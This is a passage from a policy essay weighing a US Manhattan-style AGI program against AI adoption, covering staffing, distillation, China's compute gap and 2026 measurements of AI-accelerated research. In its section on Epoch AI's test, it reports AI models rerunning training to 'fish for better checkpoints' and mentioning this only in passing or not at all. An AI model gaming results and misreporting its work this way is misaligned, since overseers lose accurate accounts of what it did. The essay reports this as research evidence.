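If the project were secret, its staff would need security clearances. In 2024 and 2025, the fastest 90 percent of top-secret clearances for defense contractors' employees took about eight months on average. Agencies can grant interim clearances, and Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred researchers would not overwhelm the system. Clearing most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees during a race would be much harder, and an eight-month delay would use up most of the time gained by merging the developers' chips.

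Citizenship may be a bigger obstacle than waiting times. Normally only US citizens qualify for a clearance, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked authors at a major AI conference, found that in 2022 slightly more of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Together, the two groups made up about three quarters of the total. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become US citizens and could get clearances. But a project justified by fear of China would find it difficult to employ Chinese citizens, who are a significant part of the workforce it would need.

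The Manhattan Project had a similar problem and mostly ignored it. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, did not become an American citizen until July 1944. Security officers objected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, and General Groves ordered them to clear him anyway. Groves put speed first, which worked with Fermi and Oppenheimer, but the project also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. An AI project would face the same choice between losing talented people and risking letting in a spy.

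### Whether researchers would stay

OpenAI provides the most direct evidence of how AI researchers behave when control of their company changes. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. The board reinstated him. The episode shows how quickly nearly all of a laboratory's staff could move. But the employees never had to carry out the threat, they had a well-paid alternative, and many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale if OpenAI survived.

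Employees have resisted military work less drastically. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, so the protest succeeded without a large departure. But the small number of resignations suggests that most people who dislike their employer's work for the state will stay in their jobs.

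Patriotism and the fear of a German bomb kept scientists at Los Alamos for about two years. Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project was an exception, but many scientists left for universities soon after the war ended. It is uncertain whether fear of China would keep AI researchers in a government program in peacetime, particularly those who think a race for superintelligence is itself the danger.

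Ownership, as well as politics, would affect whether staff stayed. Anthropic's employees hold shares in a company that might be worth $1.5 trillion when it goes public. If the government bought it at that price, which is more than eleven years of spending at the Manhattan Project's share, many of the staff would be rich enough to retire. If it paid nothing, as Ackerman wants, they would have good reason to be angry. A contract would let employees keep their shares and their incentive to stay.

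Staff numbers could matter less if AI systems take over more of the research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, as saying that the company's central plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. With AI doing more of the research, a government project could manage with a small team and a great many chips. But it would need the best models, which belong to the companies, so the government would have to buy access to them or take them.

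A program staffed by civil servants would therefore start well behind private developers, because it would pay a fraction as much and exclude many of the best candidates, and the work might not attract the rest. Paying companies to use their existing staff avoids most of these problems, but the companies would then decide who worked on the project and could withdraw them, as Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the Pentagon showed.

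## Whether being first would bring a lasting advantage

If the government pooled the American companies' chips, its project might reach a given level of AI most of a year before any company would. A program that only added money might gain a few months. Either lead would justify spending more than $100 billion a year and accepting some risk of sabotage only if the country that arrived first could use its lead before rivals caught up. Much of the dispute over a crash program is about whether it could. Kuiken thought second place would mean a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". Narayanan and Kapoor expect rivals to copy new methods quickly and the economy to absorb them slowly, so they think arriving early would hardly matter.

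Suppose an American project doubles the pace at which its models improve while a Chinese rival continues at the old pace. If the rival has to make every discovery itself, the gap grows each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival can copy whatever the Americans had six months earlier, it is never more than six months behind, however fast the Americans go. But those six months would contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so even a short lead would be worth more than it used to be. The value of being first therefore depends on how long copying takes and how much the leader can do in the meantime.

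### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap between models by counting the months a follower takes to match a leading model's score on some set of tests. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. By November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the American lead at three to six months and thought it was stretching to nine. Parekh writes a newsletter, and his estimate is less careful than Epoch AI's.

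The gap between closed and open-weight models is similar to the gap between American and Chinese models. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models matched the closed ones after about three months on average. The best open-weight models now come from China, so the two gaps have largely become the same one. Openness still matters separately because the rest of the world is never much further behind OpenAI or Anthropic than the best open model is, however large their lead over other companies.

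Competitors have adopted new methods about as fast as they have matched higher scores. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024, and hid the model's full reasoning from users partly to keep competitors from copying it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

These measurements favor the objectors, but they have two weaknesses. A follower that tunes its models to well-known tests will look closer to the leader than it is. The comparisons also cover only released models, and the American companies have better ones they haven't released.

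### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, and companies commonly use it to make small versions of their own large models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

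On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique.

It is less clear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the official was defending a policy and the developers would like credit for their own work. Luong's finding that developers everywhere now use methods from Chinese laboratories suggests that copying is not the whole explanation.

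If Chinese companies keep up mainly by distilling American models, the United States could lengthen its lead by controlling access to those models, which would cost far less than a new Manhattan Project. If distillation is a minor factor, controlling access would do little to lengthen the lead, and a government project would probably face competent rivals soon after it finished.

A project that never released its model would be safe from distillation, because nobody outside could query it, but it would still have to prevent theft. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote the forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very fast progress. They think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the model itself.

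According to Parekh, the US government and American companies acted in November 2026 to restrict three things Chinese developers had depended on: distillation, Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and chips rented in data centers just outside it. The gap between American and Chinese developers over the following year should therefore be good evidence of whether leads last, but it will be hard to isolate the effect of distillation because the three restrictions came at the same time.

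### The gap in computing power

Computing power is the strongest reason to expect an American lead to persist, because chips are harder to copy than ideas. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held.

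They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type were operating there. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 14 times as much computing power. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's.

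The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites may widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have computing capacity equivalent to 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion would have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, so Horinger's capacity would fall from 7% of the leading American site's to about 4%.

China's difficulty is making the chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. This is partly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more, but expects its advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times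 to 9 times. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Nvidia would produce about 99 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The estimates of one twenty-fifth and one ninety-ninth may differ so much because they treat stockpiled and smuggled parts differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, projecting that a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. Under any of these estimates, Huawei is unlikely to close the gap this decade.

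But Chinese companies also use foreign chips. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China rented foreign computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is a dozen times Horinger's capacity this year, and the 2027 figure is well above the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. American sales could also narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

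The size of the American lead in computing power depends heavily on export rules and cloud contracts, which the government can tighten without a project to build AGI. The lead could shrink even during a crash program if officials allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

The compute gap is also a problem for supporters of a crash program because it has produced such a short lead. A fourteenfold difference in site capacity corresponds to more than a year and a half of growth in the largest training runs, yet Chinese models trail by only three to nine months. Rented chips explain some of this, and distillation probably explains more. Still, the three- to fivefold advantage from pooling the American companies' chips might gain less than the year Berg and Ho estimated.

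### Models that stay inside the companies

The true American lead may be longer, mainly because companies use their best models internally before selling them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that progress appears to be speeding up only when one counts them. He also thinks the companies run their own AI with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary customer can use. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but fewer chips to run them on.

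A company that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it has a three-month head start that does not show up in comparisons of public models. Nobody outside the companies can say how much this adds to the lead. Companies can't hold models back for long, since they need customers to pay for their chips, and a rival that sells sooner may take those customers. A government project would not need customers and could keep its best model private for years. This is an advantage for anyone who wants a lasting lead, although only people inside the project could then use the model.

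Nuclear weapons could limit the advantage of building AGI first. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To attack safely, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once or build an almost perfect defense. It could not test either plan under real conditions, and the enemy could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

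If Fearon is right, a lead in AGI might make the United States richer and stronger than China without enabling it to dictate to China. He thinks the more serious danger is that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and reaching AGI first would do little to prevent that. An advocate of racing could reply that a superintelligence might find a method that no political scientist has thought of. That is possible, but relying on it would require much stronger evidence of a sudden jump in ability than a gap of a few months provides.

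### The argument that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the most detailed case for such a jump. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Their central claim is that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make most of the essay's calculations irrelevant.

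They first dispute the claim that AI spreads slowly, because they think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, when the boldest ones determine the speed. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to adopt a prediction tool, but a doctor can use a chatbot with only a browser. The group cites a study finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another finding that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people use AI for only a small share of their working hours. The group replies that hours are a poor measure, because a government official could take a whole tariff policy from one conversation.

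The more important argument is that only adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military matters. The companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models, so they could speed up AI research while most of the economy had hardly changed. They might then use the resulting AI to get around other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

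This argument answers the electricity comparison well, because an AI company can use AI to develop better AI, whereas a factory owner in 1900 could not use a motor to invent better motors. It is weaker on what happens once better AI exists. The large gains from electricity came when owners rebuilt their factories, while a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has changed only one decision. The idea that a superintelligence would persuade officials to remove the remaining obstacles also assumes it would have the kind of power that Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold.

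The group also disputes how much Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world learning to slow AI development. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed. The group responds that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from how much data today's AI needs. It sees no reason that AI must always need that much data, or even as much as a human does. It applies the same reasoning to social science, where a more data-efficient AI might learn a great deal from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day.

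The driving example is persuasive for skills that people already have, but less so for facts that nobody knows, such as a new drug's effects after five years. These limits on learning don't apply to AI research itself, though, because most of its experiments run on computers and harm nobody.

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the AI Futures Project expects AI self-improvement to cause a sudden takeoff. They disagree about how steeply progress will rise, which people can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, while the AI Futures Project expects a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compares it to a mountain face that is continuous but too steep to ski down.

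### What the 2026 measurements found

Over eleven weeks ending in October 2026, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, training and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

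The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developers. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than it looked, or that its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors'. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

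Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers," so readers have to take much of the case on trust. The stated reason is some evidence of a lead, because Anthropic would have little to hide if its rivals already knew how to do the same.

Several forecasters changed their minds after reading the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In its securities filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect that during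 2027 some company will have automated researchers that it would choose, working without any people, over the best human team working without AI.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The surprise is a reason to take fast progress more seriously, but also to doubt forecasts that one assessment can change so much. If METR's figure for all developers is the right one, and AI again explains 80% of the speed-up, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

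In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

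On November 29, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant models released after the October report, or something looser than the report measured, such as engineers working faster with AI tools. The report's figures deserve more weight than a remark in an interview, but they may already be out of date.

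*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can do AI research themselves. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a better way to refine a trained model. It then compared their methods with a recent human-designed one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

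Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), and mentioned it only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention it. A company that relied on such models as researchers would have to check everything they produced, which would use up some of the time they saved.

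Newer models did better, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but they still did not match the human method, even though they had probably learned about it in training. The test covers only one method, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast.

Other evidence points to the same division between work that a computer can and can't check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable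 Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, draws the same conclusion from two case studies. In a study that Kirgis and colleagues published in July, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the questions' original authors rejected both results.

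The 2026 evidence suggests that AI affects the speed of AI research but cannot do the research alone. Better engineering could matter a great deal, since much of an AI company's work is engineering. But people would still choose the questions and judge the answers, and their number would limit how much the research could speed up.

### Results that would move each side

Repeating Epoch AI's experiment with ten or twenty human methods that the models had never seen would be the most useful test of the normal-technology view. If AI matched most of them without inflating its results, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that open-ended research resists automation would be false. METR's staff adopting tests that AI had designed would also be evidence against the claim. A doubled pace of progress at several companies on tasks without automatic checks would be stronger evidence still, because it would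 show that the speed-up had reached the part of research that now depends on human judgment.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate over self-improvement rests on weaker data than most people realize and that experiments would help most. For example, researchers could give similar teams very different amounts of computing power. If the teams with fewer chips made nearly as much progress, huge numbers of automated researchers could probably speed up the work even before companies built more data centers. If they made much less progress, extra researchers, human or automated, would add little because chips would be the bottleneck.

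Supporters of a crash program can test their case against the gap between American and Chinese models. American companies have more chips and may be improving their models twice as fast, and the U.S. government has now acted against distillation, smuggling and rented computing. If Chinese models still trail by three to six months at the end of 2027, it will be very hard to argue that a further American effort would create a lasting lead. If the gap has passed a year and is still growing, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that rivals soon catch up will look wrong.

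A decisive advantage requires both fast self-improvement and slow copying, so acceleration alone would not justify the program. If AI research sped up but China could steal or copy the results within months, the United States would gain more from guarding its models than from building them sooner. If copying became slow but AI research did not speed up, the United States would keep its lead, but that lead would amount to only a few months of ordinary progress. Lifland and colleagues expect fast self-improvement, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they do not think the companies are on track to control what they would build.

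## Whether a crash program would draw effort away from adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think a crash program that gained only a few months on China would aim at the wrong stage, in addition to its cost. In AI Snake Oil they wrote that in a contest between great powers, which country builds AGI first matters less than which is better at putting AI to use. They took this idea from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

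### Ding's theory

Historians and political scientists often explain the rise of great powers by "leading sectors", arguing that a country dominates a fast-growing new industry, such as textiles or chemicals, and its near-monopoly helps it overtake its rivals. Ding thinks the speed at which a country spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy matters more, because productivity then rises in every industry that adopts it. By his account, although Germany's chemists were more celebrated, the United States overtook Britain through machine tools and manufacturing methods that many industries could use.

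Ding argues that countries adopt new technologies at different speeds mostly because of differences in what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. Examples include the mechanics' institutes that held night lectures during Britain's industrial revolution and university computer science degrees in the computer age.

Japan is Ding's most useful case for this dispute. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, so on the leading-sector account Japan should have overtaken the United States. As late as 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." But American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding argues that this happened because American universities had trained many more people who could write and adapt software, so computers spread faster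 and further through the American economy. In Japan, computers did not change service industries enough to raise productivity across the country.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book, which are mostly admiring but doubt parts of it, along with his reply. David Kang thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States and too comfortable to reform. Its economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that at its peak in the early 1990s Japan had 71% of American GDP and 85% of American GDP per person. These figures must use different exchange rates, since a country with half of America's people and 85% of its income per person would have an economy a little over 40% as large. Kang is therefore probably right about total size. But a small population does not explain why Japan also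 failed to pass the United States in output per person, and Ding's theory offers an explanation.

The main criticism, from Daniel Drezner, is that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure which new technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and the gains arrive decades later, after the politicians who funded them have left office. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding identifies good training institutions by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding answers that researchers can spot general-purpose technologies early, for instance by counting how many classes of patent mention them.

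Wei and Solingen's point is the more damaging one for AI. Most people on both sides already expect AI to be useful nearly everywhere, but a government that accepted Ding's theory would still not know exactly which schools or programs to fund instead of AGI. Ding's advice on what leaders should avoid is stronger. He thinks the United States is well placed to spread AI but could undermine that advantage by turning away Chinese students, who add to its supply of AI engineers.

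His theory is also about economic power over decades, so it leaves the military case for racing untouched.

### What a race would take away

The misallocation argument applies Ding's theory to a crash program. Companies and public agencies need scarce resources to adopt AI. If a race to AGI uses them up, the country loses worker training, usable data, digital records and better public services. Money, chips, electricity, skilled people and political attention could all be in short supply, but the race and adoption compete for some of them much more than for others.

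Training and customer use compete directly for chips, since a chip can't do both at once. If chip production were fixed, a program that added 18% to the big cloud companies' investment, and spent its money in roughly the same way, would get about 15% of the supply. But chip sales are growing by about 2.5 times a year, or around 17% every two months, so the program would set everyone else back by about two months. The delay would be longer for small firms and schools, which are the last to get chips when prices rise, and a wide DX rating would make it worse.

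An AGI program would compete with other users for electricity only locally and for a time. A new data center can delay a factory's connection to the same grid, but a power plant built for the program would keep producing after the program ended. The best reply to the misallocation argument is that such infrastructure remains useful, and this applies to data centers too. Once a training run is over, the same chips could run models for hospitals, though the government might not allow that if the site were secret.

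A crash program and adoption would mostly need different skilled people. The program would need the few thousand researchers who know how to train the most capable models, while the work of fitting AI into a county hospital falls to software staff, consultants, managers and nurses. Both would need engineers who build AI products, and a program that bid up their pay would make those products more expensive.

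A crash program would take money from adoption only if Congress chose to fund one at the expense of the other. Companies pay for most adoption from their own budgets, and the government can borrow for a crash program. Schools, clinics and benefit offices are more exposed because they depend partly on federal money that Congress decides on every year.

Of the resources a crash program could draw away from adoption, political attention is the hardest to measure and may matter most. Ding points out in his reply to the reviewers that policies for spreading a technology have weak political support because they benefit many people a little each. A crash program would pay a handful of large companies that already employ lobbyists, while small firms that would benefit from training may not know that they would.

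### An illustrative budget

Suppose the government wants to spend $130 billion a year on an AGI program and $30 billion on adoption. The adoption money would pay for worker training, digital records, advice for small firms, and $6 billion of computing for schools and clinics. These figures are invented, but the AGI program's share of GDP would be close to the Manhattan Project's.

| What happens | AGI program | Adoption package | Loss to adoption |
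|---|---|---|---|
| Congress caps the total at $140 billion and funds AGI first | $130 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Congress borrows for the AGI program | $130 billion | $30 billion | None |
| Congress borrows, but the program raises the price of computing by 30% | $130 billion | $30 billion | $1.4 billion in buying power |
| Congress passes only one AI bill, for AGI | $130 billion | Nothing | $30 billion |

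The 30% increase matches the rise in AI chip rental prices in early 2026. It would reduce what the $6 billion could buy to the equivalent of $4.6 billion, a loss of less than 5% of the whole package. Congress would do far more damage by capping the total or by losing interest after one bill.

The argument therefore holds if Congress gives AI a fixed budget, or considers AI dealt with once it has funded a crash program. It mostly fails if Congress funds the crash program and adoption separately. It also fails if Congress never meant to spend anything on adoption, because there would be no adoption money to divert. That last case is fairly likely, given Drezner's doubts about politicians' patience.

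### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Supporters of a crash program can reply that adoption is already fast and does not need the government's help, and that better models would speed it up. Data from 2026 support the claim that adoption is fast quite well for the number of users, but much less well for how much they use AI.

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% a year later, although the bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when a presidential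 order obliged it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI by October, against 21.1% of those with five to nine.

Businesses have also become better at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed describes a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared their forecasts with what happened six months later. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were.

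In the same Census survey, these firms' uses of AI look more modest. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed answers from the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, while production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% had them using it for writing or editing. Only about one business in ten answered the survey, as Bonney and colleagues note, so firms with an interest in AI could be over-represented.

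Surveys of workers find more users, partly because some people use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it. In Gallup's poll for the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs, but only 15% used it every day (Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026)). In another national survey, 45.2% of workers used generative AI in May (Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (2026)). Workers spent 6.3% of all working hours using it and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. The share of hours spent using it is low but nearly double the highest estimate for August 2024.

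Executives use AI even less, averaging 1.5 hours a week in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but that most of them had seen no change in how they worked with colleagues. Most companies seem to have added AI to existing jobs without reorganizing the work around it, much as early factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been.

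These figures also allow a rough test of how much better models would help. If AI takes up 6.3% of working hours and saves 2.2% of them, each hour of use saves about 21 minutes. A new model that raised this by a fifth would bring the total saving to about 2.6%. Using today's models for 7.6% of working hours would have the same effect. The share of hours rose by at least 2.8 percentage points in 21 months, so at the same pace it would reach 7.6% in ten months or less.

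The two gains multiply, though, and a better model probably also attracts more use. Edelman found in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. No national adoption program explains this rise. Improved models are a plausible cause, although employers were also buying more AI tools at the time. Supporters of a crash program have a fair point, since some adoption needs only a product that people want to use.

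Private spending on AI also complicates the misallocation argument. Private companies were already outspending the Manhattan Project in 2026, and business use of AI still rose by almost half. Their race evidently hasn't stopped adoption from growing, though nobody can tell how fast it would have grown otherwise. But the companies also supply products that customers can use. A government project with no customers could take the same resources and return much less to the public, at least until it released what it had built.

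### Why American companies chose Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They looked at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the chairmen wanted to know whether American policy was leaving companies to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

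Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US servers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so figures for spending on AI models would miss almost all of this use.

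The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the adoption to cost, customization and performance close to the best American models. To summarize phone calls, Airbnb evidently needed a model that was good enough, cheap to run at huge volume, and open enough for its engineers to alter, rather than the most capable one. An American program that reached AGI first would not have met that need unless the government had released the result cheaply. The chairmen propose building American open models that companies can download and adapt, which is a much narrower goal than AGI and one for which there is already demand.

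Adoption in this case may still have depended on frontier development, because the committees attribute much of the apparent Chinese progress to distillation. If they are right, the expensive American models made the cheap Chinese ones possible, and a country that stopped inventing would eventually have less new technology to spread. The investigators also chose companies that they knew or suspected were using Chinese models, so the three examples are not evidence of how common the practice is.

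Openness also has risks. The committees report that an open model released by the Chinese company Zhipu in 2026 could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Adoption can be hard to reverse, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months. The chairmen compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove.

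### An Apollo-style alternative

Some supporters of a national AI program accept much of the misallocation argument and have tried to design a program that avoids the problem. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, April 2025) proposed a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works on AGI policy at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They want the United States to lead in AGI, but they draw on Ding to argue that leadership comes from applying AI widely. They call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided.

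Their program has seven aims. It would spread AI through education and through advice offices for small businesses, like the extension offices that help American farmers. It would pay for specific uses, including personalized teaching, health care, more responsive government and cyber defense. It would also fund safety and security work, research outside the methods companies favor, a national data store, and new energy supply, particularly nuclear power. Finally, it would use diplomacy to keep competition with China from becoming a militarized race.

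Chessen and Martell's main objection to a Manhattan Project is that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also think a race decided purely by scale would favor China, which plans to build 150 reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adds five times as much generating capacity each year as the United States. The nuclear comparison is only suggestive, because cost also slowed reactor construction. Millions of Americans also took up AI in 2026 while telling pollsters they were worried about it, which suggests that distrust is a weaker barrier than Chessen and Martell believe.

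The proposal answers the misallocation argument best on political attention. If a single bill covered both AGI research and business advice, adoption would avoid the worst outcome in the illustrative budget, which was having to compete for a second bill. The named uses would also give managers something to check, and citizens would notice better schools and clinics sooner than they would notice AGI.

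But adoption would still have to compete for money inside the program. Chessen and Martell suggest spending about $100 billion a year without saying how they would divide it. Reactors and secure data centers cost far more than advice offices, so adoption work could easily end up with a small share, and officials under pressure to beat China would be tempted to cut it first. Protecting the best models from theft, as they propose, would also make those models harder to spread. They do not mention the cheap open models that the House investigation found companies choosing.

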